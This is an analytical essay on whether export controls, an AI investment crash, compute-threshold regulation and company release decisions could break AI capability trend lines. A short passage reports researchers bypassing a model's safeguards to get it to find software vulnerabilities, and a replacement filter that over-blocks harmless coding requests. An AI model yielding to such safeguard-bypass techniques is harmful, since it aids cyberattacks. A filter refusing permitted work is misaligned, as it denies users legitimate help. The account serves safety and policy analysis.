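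Early forecasts underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. In 2025 Lutnick told Congress that it would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it produced 800,000, many of them with foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Even so, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI's median estimates show:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
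| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| The same for 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | just under 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and it could be around 1% through 2028 if Huawei used only high-bandwidth memory made in China. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out that year. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

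Chinese companies that expect the controls to last have a reason to build their own chips, but the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many they can build and how good the chips are. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Its later V4 model runs on Chinese chips, although Kumar and Sahu report that DeepSeek probably trained it on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

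### A small effect or a delayed one

One interpretation is that the controls slowed the growth of China's computing power but hardly affected what its models can do. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking without seriously slowing improvements in Chinese models. Kumar and Sahu similarly conclude that the gap in chips grew while the gap between models shrank.

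A forecaster who assumed in 2022 that the relationship between computing power and capability would stay the same under the controls would have predicted that Chinese companies would fall further behind. But the controls gave those companies new reasons to economize, and the relationship changed. This would fit Lucas's argument well, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody can separate the efficiency work that the controls caused from the work that the companies would have done anyway.

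The other interpretation is that the controls' main effect is still to come. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* notes that they came into full effect only in October 2023, and that DeepSeek had used chips it could legally import before then. It adds that the controls are meant to limit China's total computing power for training, so one project's success doesn't show that they failed. The stockpile of foreign memory is only now running out, and renting chips abroad was largely unrestricted until last month.

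Export controls may also affect the use of models more than their training. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had to restrict access to it, presumably because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. However, AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, so poor management of data centres could be part of the problem.

A prediction of a delayed effect is hard to disprove because its supporters can always move the date. AI Frontiers suggested in July 2025 that the gap in chip access might grow over the next year or two and let American companies train significantly better models. Most of that period has passed, and the estimated capability lag is still six to nine months.

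The next two years should be more informative, since stockpiles will be smaller and renting compute abroad will be harder. If capability follows compute after a delay, the lag should start to grow, perhaps by two to four months a year given Epoch AI's estimated growth rates. If the lag stays at six to nine months through 2028 while the compute gap keeps widening, the claim that the effect is merely delayed will be much harder to defend.

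A stable lag would not prove that computing power matters little, because Chinese developers learn from American models by distilling them and reading published research. They can therefore maintain a roughly constant lag with far less compute than the leaders need. Their progress would then depend partly on how fast American companies advance and how much those companies reveal, and a trend line fitted to Chinese models alone would leave out both factors.

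## Investment and the possibility of a market crash

Unlike export controls, which changed the rules for companies in one country, a fall in expected profits would change the incentives of every AI company at once, because they all commit money to computing power before they know what it will earn.

### Spending ahead of revenue

Five companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In the third quarter, all except Microsoft spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure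 at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports.

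Much of this money depends on revenue that does not exist yet. In November 2025, Anthropic had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion and announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders with the lease payments.

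The interest rates reflect how much the lenders worry about not being repaid. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and most of that debt pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no such promise and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders would also be repaid last. If lenders came to doubt Anthropic's future revenue, they would charge more interest or refuse to lend.

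Chip orders can fall by a much larger percentage than forecasts of chip demand. Suppose a company has 1 million chips and expects to need 3 million next year, so it plans to order 2 million. If it cuts its forecast by a third, to 2 million, it will order only 1 million, half as many as it had planned.

### How long a crash would take to reach AI models

A crash would affect share prices first, then borrowing, then new orders. The wait between an order and a working system depends on its size. Epoch AI made these estimates in 2025:

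| Investment in compute | What it requires | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

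Chips do not start running as soon as they are delivered. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of about 16 million were in use by then if chips take one quarter to start running, or about 12 million if they take two. Training adds a further delay. To match companies' spending to their models, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that models came out about a quarter after the spending.

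Chips ordered before a crash could therefore keep arriving for about six months, and data centres already under construction could keep opening for a year or two. The lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs expect to lend the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Companies might cancel some orders, and a company short of cash could immediately rent fewer chips. But training compute might stay on trend for a year after expectations collapsed.

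Growth can also slow without a crash if investors wait longer before spending more. Epoch AI argued that investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns before each one, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. At its growth rate at the time, 2.2× a year, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but allowing for longer waits moved the date to about 2035. This slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

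### Whether growth in chip capacity has already slowed

Epoch AI reported on 9 January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months, and on 29 October that new capacity was doubling every 9 months. The wording suggests that the first figure counts all existing chips and the second only additions, so the difference may not mean that chip growth slowed during the year.

Both figures measure the computing power of chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI fitted the January figure to sales since 2022, while the October figure starts in 2024 and so leaves out the surge of 2023. According to the sales data behind the January estimate, chips sold in the last quarter of 2022 had the power of roughly 90,000 H100s, and chips sold a year later had the power of about 530,000. Including 2023 raises the average growth rate to 3.3× a year (90% confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×), compared with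 2.5× since 2024. The two figures are evidence that growth slowed after 2023, but not that it slowed this year.

Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a gap between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

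A crash would show up in quarterly chip sales much sooner than in the total stock of chips. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and after a crash it would keep rising as long as companies bought chips faster than they retired old ones.

### From slower compute growth to slower progress

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI capabilities in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025. Their model has two equations:

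$$Y = F(AC)$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In the first equation, $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, so $AC$ is effective compute. The function $F$ turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments, $\lambda$ measures how much additional experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

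Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of $A$ and $E$, that means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

If algorithms improved faster than this, ideas would become harder to find too quickly for experiments to compensate, and progress would slow again.

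The first equation implies that the time horizon grows at the combined rate of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by a number $\gamma$. This is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. The researchers assume that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so both grow at the rate $g$ of total research and development (R&D) compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

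$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the researchers infer that $\gamma$ is constant too. The coefficient of $g$ is then constant, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. In OpenAI's data the two grew at nearly the same rate, so the constant is close to one. If compute grows 3.3× a year, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to about 1.8× a year, the doubling time becomes 14 months.

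A single slope fits the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models well, which supports a constant $\gamma$ over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families.

Their forecast extends OpenAI's spending projections beyond 2030 by keeping compute growth at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because models reach any given time horizon later and more of the growth happens after compute has slowed. Longer tasks have longer delays for the same reason. If extra compute also helps less at larger scale, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

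### What the model holds fixed

The model gives a more causal account than a regression on the date, but Lucas's objection still applies. Its constant comes from years in which compute grew steadily, so the data cannot show what happens when growth slows. Any two series that grow steadily have a constant ratio of growth rates, even if neither affects the other.

The Llama and Qwen results provide separate evidence about $\gamma$, because compute varies while the training methods stay the same. They do not test how algorithmic progress responds to fewer experiments, and that part of the model depends more on how companies run their research.

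Companies could also change how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. After a crash, a company might run fewer experiments to protect its next large model. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues set $\gamma$ to about 0.45 and $\lambda/\beta$ to about 0.95. With those values, doubling the share for final training from 10% to 20% would eventually lengthen the time horizon by only about 30%, less than three months of progress at the old rate.

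A more serious problem is that the constant may already have changed. The time horizons METR measures grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, or about 11× a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in 2025. These figures imply a constant of about 1.7 instead of 1. Nine months is a short period and individual time horizons are uncertain, but the change is large, and it happened without a break in the compute trend. Halving compute growth would still halve time horizon growth, but with the higher constant every milestone would arrive earlier.

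The researchers acknowledge that their model also leaves out AI systems that speed up AI research. In their second equation, only more computing power for experiments produces better algorithms. That assumption is harder to defend now that there is evidence of AI accelerating research at leading companies. If AI systems can find better algorithms without more chips, a crash would delay progress less than the model predicts. But these systems also need chips, so a shortage could slow them.

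Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. In the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%, if staff numbers keep growing as before. After a crash, companies would probably hire fewer people, moving the figure back towards 50%.

### The telecoms bust after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and large network operators such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. According to the trade association USTelecom, American operators' capital spending fell from about $118 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003.

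Internet traffic kept growing while spending collapsed. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American networks roughly quadrupled, from 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000 to 140,000 at the end of 2002. Extrapolating past trends would have been about right for traffic but badly wrong for spending. Traffic growth slowed only later in the decade.

Internet traffic could grow because operators had laid far more cable than they needed, and better equipment let each fibre carry more data. AI companies have less spare capacity. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Chips also become outdated much faster than cables. After a crash, people might use AI more as prices fell, but companies could not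 keep training ever larger models for long without buying more chips. In this respect, training compute resembles telecoms spending more than internet traffic.

Suppose a bust of similar size had halved spending on AI chips at the end of 2025 and kept it there for three years, while each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year. By a rough calculation, the global stock of computing power would still grow about 1.4× a year, because even half of 2025's purchases would be large compared with the existing stock. Over three years it would grow 2.7×, compared with 27× if it had kept tripling every year.

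If leading companies' compute grew at the same rate as the global stock, the model of Whitfill and colleagues would predict that time horizons double about every two years instead of every 7 months. Those companies could reduce the slowdown by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the total in operation at the end of 2025, and the five companies with the most compute for frontier AI probably used less than half together. If a company doubled its share over the three years, the time horizon of its AI systems would double about every 15 months.

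### How likely a crash is

Investors have become more nervous. On 30 October 2026 the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, its worst day since June, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. During a similar slump in June, Veiga (2026) reported in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* that investors were questioning whether AI could earn enough to justify its cost.

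The companies have not cut back so far. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled in the last week of October that they would keep investing. In June, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, and by the end of October they planned to spend as much as $740 billion. In terms of the Lucas critique, a one-day fall in share prices is a shock, and it becomes a regime change only if companies and lenders lower their expectations and keep them low.

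The main reason to expect a crash is that the companies increasingly depend on money from investors and lenders. Alphabet said in June that it was raising $80 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that failed investments could harm the wider economy, especially because companies are relying more on debt. OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because its planned compute spending for 2026 exceeds its annualized revenue, which *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put at just over $40 billion in August.

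That revenue had tripled in a year, and its growth is also the best argument against a crash. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion, so the lenders who financed its data centres early have been right so far. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on compute growth in the near term. Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same kind of deal for more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems by 2028.

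This argument is weaker for a general crash than for trouble at one company. Lenders accept lower interest because Broadcom and Google have promised to cover some of the losses, but both companies also profit from AI spending. A fall in demand for AI would hurt them just when they had to cover those losses. In the telecoms boom, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent to their own customers and suffered heavy losses when those customers failed.

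A milder slowdown is also possible. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a Wall Street veteran's view that limits on spending could prolong the boom. Epoch AI expects compute growth at the leading companies to slow within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. If they had 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, compute growth of 4× a year would require global AI investment to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

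## Regulation of AI development

A law can change an AI trend even when investors stay confident. It can limit what developers build, delay what they release, or lead them to change their plans before it takes effect. US chip controls on China limit what Chinese companies can build by restricting their access to chips. Laws aimed at AI developers more often use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply.

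### Thresholds in the EU and California

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models and could pose "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

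Staying below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold does not guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is as capable as the leading ones. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. Both provisions reduce the incentive to stay just below the threshold.

California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. The law requires written safety frameworks and incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that most of the law's requirements target developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

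Neither law caps the size of a model, but both make it more costly to cross a threshold. The EU's timetable also gave developers a reason to release models sooner. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer with a nearly finished model could gain two years by releasing it in July. Such a rush would cause a burst of releases before the deadline and a lull after it, as happens with equipment purchases when a tax credit is about to end. The incentive cannot have been very strong, since OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff.

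### How many models will cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will cover. It projects the total compute that developers will use for training each year until 2028, divides that compute among models of different sizes in proportions based on past data, and counts the models above each threshold.

A simplified example shows why the number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises quickly. Suppose developers train six models with 10²⁶ FLOP each and 30 models with 10²⁵ FLOP each. Only the first six exceed a threshold of 2×10²⁵ FLOP. If total compute then grows fivefold and each model's share stays the same, every model uses five times as much compute, and all 36 exceed the threshold.

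Kumar and Manning forecast with 90% confidence that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. They took the 10²⁶ threshold from the US AI Diffusion Rule, which the government has since mostly rescinded, but California uses the same number. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

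Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached broadly similar results for well-known models. Its median projection was about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in a pessimistic scenario where investment levels off and 528 in an optimistic one. The scenarios differ in how much companies invest and how many models they train, but none includes a response to regulation.

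Both forecasts have the weakness that Lucas described, because they apply the distribution of model sizes from years before the EU's duties began to years when exceeding a threshold brings those duties. Kumar and Manning concede that the rules may deter some developers from releasing models that would be covered.

### Training just below the line

If the duties are costly, developers have a reason to make models that would be slightly above a threshold slightly smaller. Models would then bunch, with an unusual number just below the line and a gap just above it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear rules for counting compute leave room for gaming. The AI developer Cohere makes a similar prediction in *The Limits of Thresholds*, although it has an interest in the outcome.

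No published evidence shows that developers bunch below either threshold, and no study seems to have tested for it. The available data give only a rough idea of how much bunching could matter. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and had numerical estimates for 25 of them. Nine of the 25 used less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If developers had kept those nine below the threshold, the count would have fallen from 25 to 16. The same proportional drop would reduce Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 from 103–306 models to about 66–196. Their forecast would be more than 50% too high, though the number of models would still grow several times over.

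Six of the nine were between 1.0 and 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, where a small cut in compute would have kept them below the threshold. This is only slight evidence against bunching, because all six came out before the duties began and some before the EU had adopted the law.

Bunching below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would also be hard to detect. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP could easily be listed at 0.4×10²⁵ or 2.0×10²⁵. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it.

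Even with perfect measurements, the small number of models would be a problem. Suppose 60 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. About nine would then be within a factor of two below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about nine within a factor of two above it. If three developers each moved one model from above to below, the counts would be 12 and 6. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about four by chance, so a gap of six would be weak evidence that developers had responded to the threshold.

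Bunching is much less of a threat to trend lines for the largest models. A company whose training compute grows 5× a year would be five times behind its own trend after one year below a fixed threshold, and 25 times behind after two. Few leading companies would accept that to avoid writing safety reports. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 46 times the EU threshold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold that rose with the compute of the largest models would give smaller developers a longer-lasting reason to stay below it, because their own compute would never grow far past it.

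### Compute that the thresholds miss

Developers can also keep a model below a compute threshold by getting more out of compute that the rules undercount or ignore. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI notes that the usual measure adds up all training operations as if they were equally useful. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have learned to gain far more from reasoning training, a later stage in which models practise solving problems step by step.

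The same amount of training compute can now correspond to a much more capable model. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with extra training that used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer. A developer with a base model at 9×10²⁴ FLOP could add 10% for this kind of training and reach 9.9×10²⁴, still under the EU's threshold. The EU and California both count compute used at this stage, so moving compute into it does not lower the total.

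Regulatory compute counts leave out some other work. Epoch AI says that when developers distil a large model into a smaller one, regulators typically count only the smaller model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Rules also exclude the compute used to build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Tools added after training, such as web search or a coding environment, improve performance without further training. Experiments are not counted either, although they use most of OpenAI's research and development compute.

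Under a second EU threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model was trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, a company can modify it with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount as the main threshold, without taking on those duties.

If developers respond in these ways, the compute series would flatten more than the capability series. Forecasts that use the old relationship between the two to predict capability from compute would then be too low.

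### The withdrawal of June 2026

The clearest case of a government delaying models is the executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which did not involve a compute threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes its central measure as a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, for developers to work with the government before they release frontier models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

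Anthropic released two models a week later, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cybersecurity. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that, to make sure it complied, the company had to disable the models for everyone.

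The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

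A capability series would probably not show any of this, because METR's trend line relates each model's time horizon to its release date, and Fable 5's release date is still 9 June. Even if the government had acted before the release, the effect would have been small. The table shows how far below the trend an otherwise unchanged model would appear if it came out late.

| Delay | If horizons double every 7 months | If horizons grow sixfold in 9 months |
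|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 6% lower | 12% lower |
| 30 days | 9% lower | 18% lower |
| 90 days | 25% lower | 44% lower |
| 6 months | 45% lower | 70% lower |

METR's measurements of a single model have typically been uncertain by about a factor of two, so a model would have to appear at least 50% below the trend to stand out. At the faster pace, a delay would have to last more than three months to produce a gap that large.

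If every model came out 30 days late, the trend line would move 30 days to the right and keep its slope. The slope falls only while delays are getting longer. If reviews grew from nothing to six months over three years, three years of progress would take three and a half years to appear, and the measured slope would be about 14% lower. Companies could still use the models internally during the reviews, including for research.

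The new filter may affect measurements more than the delay did. It blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator testing the public version on software tasks could therefore record a lower score even though the underlying model has not changed.

The main question for a forecaster is whether companies now expect more interventions. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an industry that had counted on a hands-off administration and was struggling with the change. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, whose framework the administration has not published. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy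 is suing for information about it. Lucas thought that economists could predict responses to a policy only if people understood the rule behind it. Companies that can't read the rule, and forecasters trying to predict what those companies will do, have to guess from individual cases.

### Bills to require approval or limit growth

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

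| Proposal | Main measure | Status | Likely effect on a capability series |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate | Later releases, and some that never happen |
| SAFE AI Act | Government power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft | A lower slope while limits apply |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block models, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a House bill from July | Little, unless the government blocks a model |

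Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would limit what companies may build, so a trend line could not continue past whatever level the law defined.

The SAFE AI Act would be the most direct test of Lucas's argument, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. A company that expected a limit on growth would have a reason to grow as much as possible before the limit began, especially if regulators measured later growth from the level it had reached. Capabilities could then rise faster than the trend for 18 months and more slowly afterwards. A forecaster who refitted the trend during those 18 months would predict faster growth just before growth slowed.

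These bills may not pass. In mid-September senators expected no movement on the AI bills before them, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Congress could also make intervention harder. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft Anthropic has circulated could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

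### Whether the rules are too mild to matter

One objection is that regulation has been too weak to disturb any trend, and SB 53 supports this view. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, for instance by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn companies' voluntary commitments into public duties without freezing the technology. Such a law gives a company that already publishes a safety framework little reason to change its training plans, so it is a modest intervention in Leeper and Zha's terms.

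The EU's duties are broader, but they too mostly require testing, reporting and security. In November 2026, 15 months after those duties began, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute had grown 5× a year on average since 2020, and nothing suggests that the EU has slowed this growth.

The objection is convincing for compute trends up to now but weaker for series that depend on releases. The government withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch without any new law from Congress, so counting the AI laws in force understates what a government can do. Policy is also still changing. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a requirement that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53.

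The fact that a trend has continued under disclosure rules does not show how it would respond to a licensing system or a limit on growth. Developers have not yet faced either for long enough to show their effects. Forecasters can reasonably assume that regulation will have little effect on training compute next year, but one of these proposals could become law by 2030.

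## How AI companies' choices alter the measured trend

AI companies can change the measured trend without any new law, and sometimes without changing the pace of AI progress. They decide which models outsiders can test, which figures to publish and which tests to train for. A forecaster who mistakes the effect of these decisions for a change in the pace of progress will extrapolate the wrong slope.

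### Models that outsiders cannot test

Many capability trends use only public models. Nolan (2026) reported on 7 April that Anthropic was giving a preview of its most advanced model, Claude Mythos, only to selected technology and cybersecurity firms, because it feared the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. Roughly 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more and that its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with the model (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A trend based only on public models would leave out Mythos Preview, although selected organisations were using it from early April.

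Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use nine weeks after the preview. Like the government delays of 2026, that gap is too short to distinguish from the usual measurement error. Companies may hold later models back for much longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

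Suppose the time horizon of a company's best model doubles every four months, but the company releases nothing for a year. The public series stays flat while the internal time horizon grows eightfold, then jumps eightfold in a day when the company releases its best model. A forecaster who follows the most recent growth rate, an approach Hendry's results support after a location shift, would predict stagnation before the release and explosive growth after it, even though the technology improved steadily throughout.

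Which series matters depends on the question. Public models are a reasonable guide for forecasting how AI will affect office work, because that depends on what employers can buy. A forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research needs data on the models that AI companies use themselves.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell a company that withholds models from one that has slowed down, because in both cases they see only that no model has been released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security, which slows development as well as release. Spending data can help, since a company that keeps buying more computing power is probably still training larger models.

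Published results can also show what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows that Anthropic's internal models can do far more than a flat public series would suggest. It can't be plotted on a trend line, though, because it came without a time horizon or a comparable score for earlier models.

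### Training compute that companies keep secret

If a developer does not publish a model's training compute, researchers have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of their capacity used. For instance, OpenAI reported that training a 2020 image model took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25×10¹⁴ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that training used 30% of that, which gives 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. The second method calculates the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data. The third estimates compute from test scores and is used for models about which little is known.

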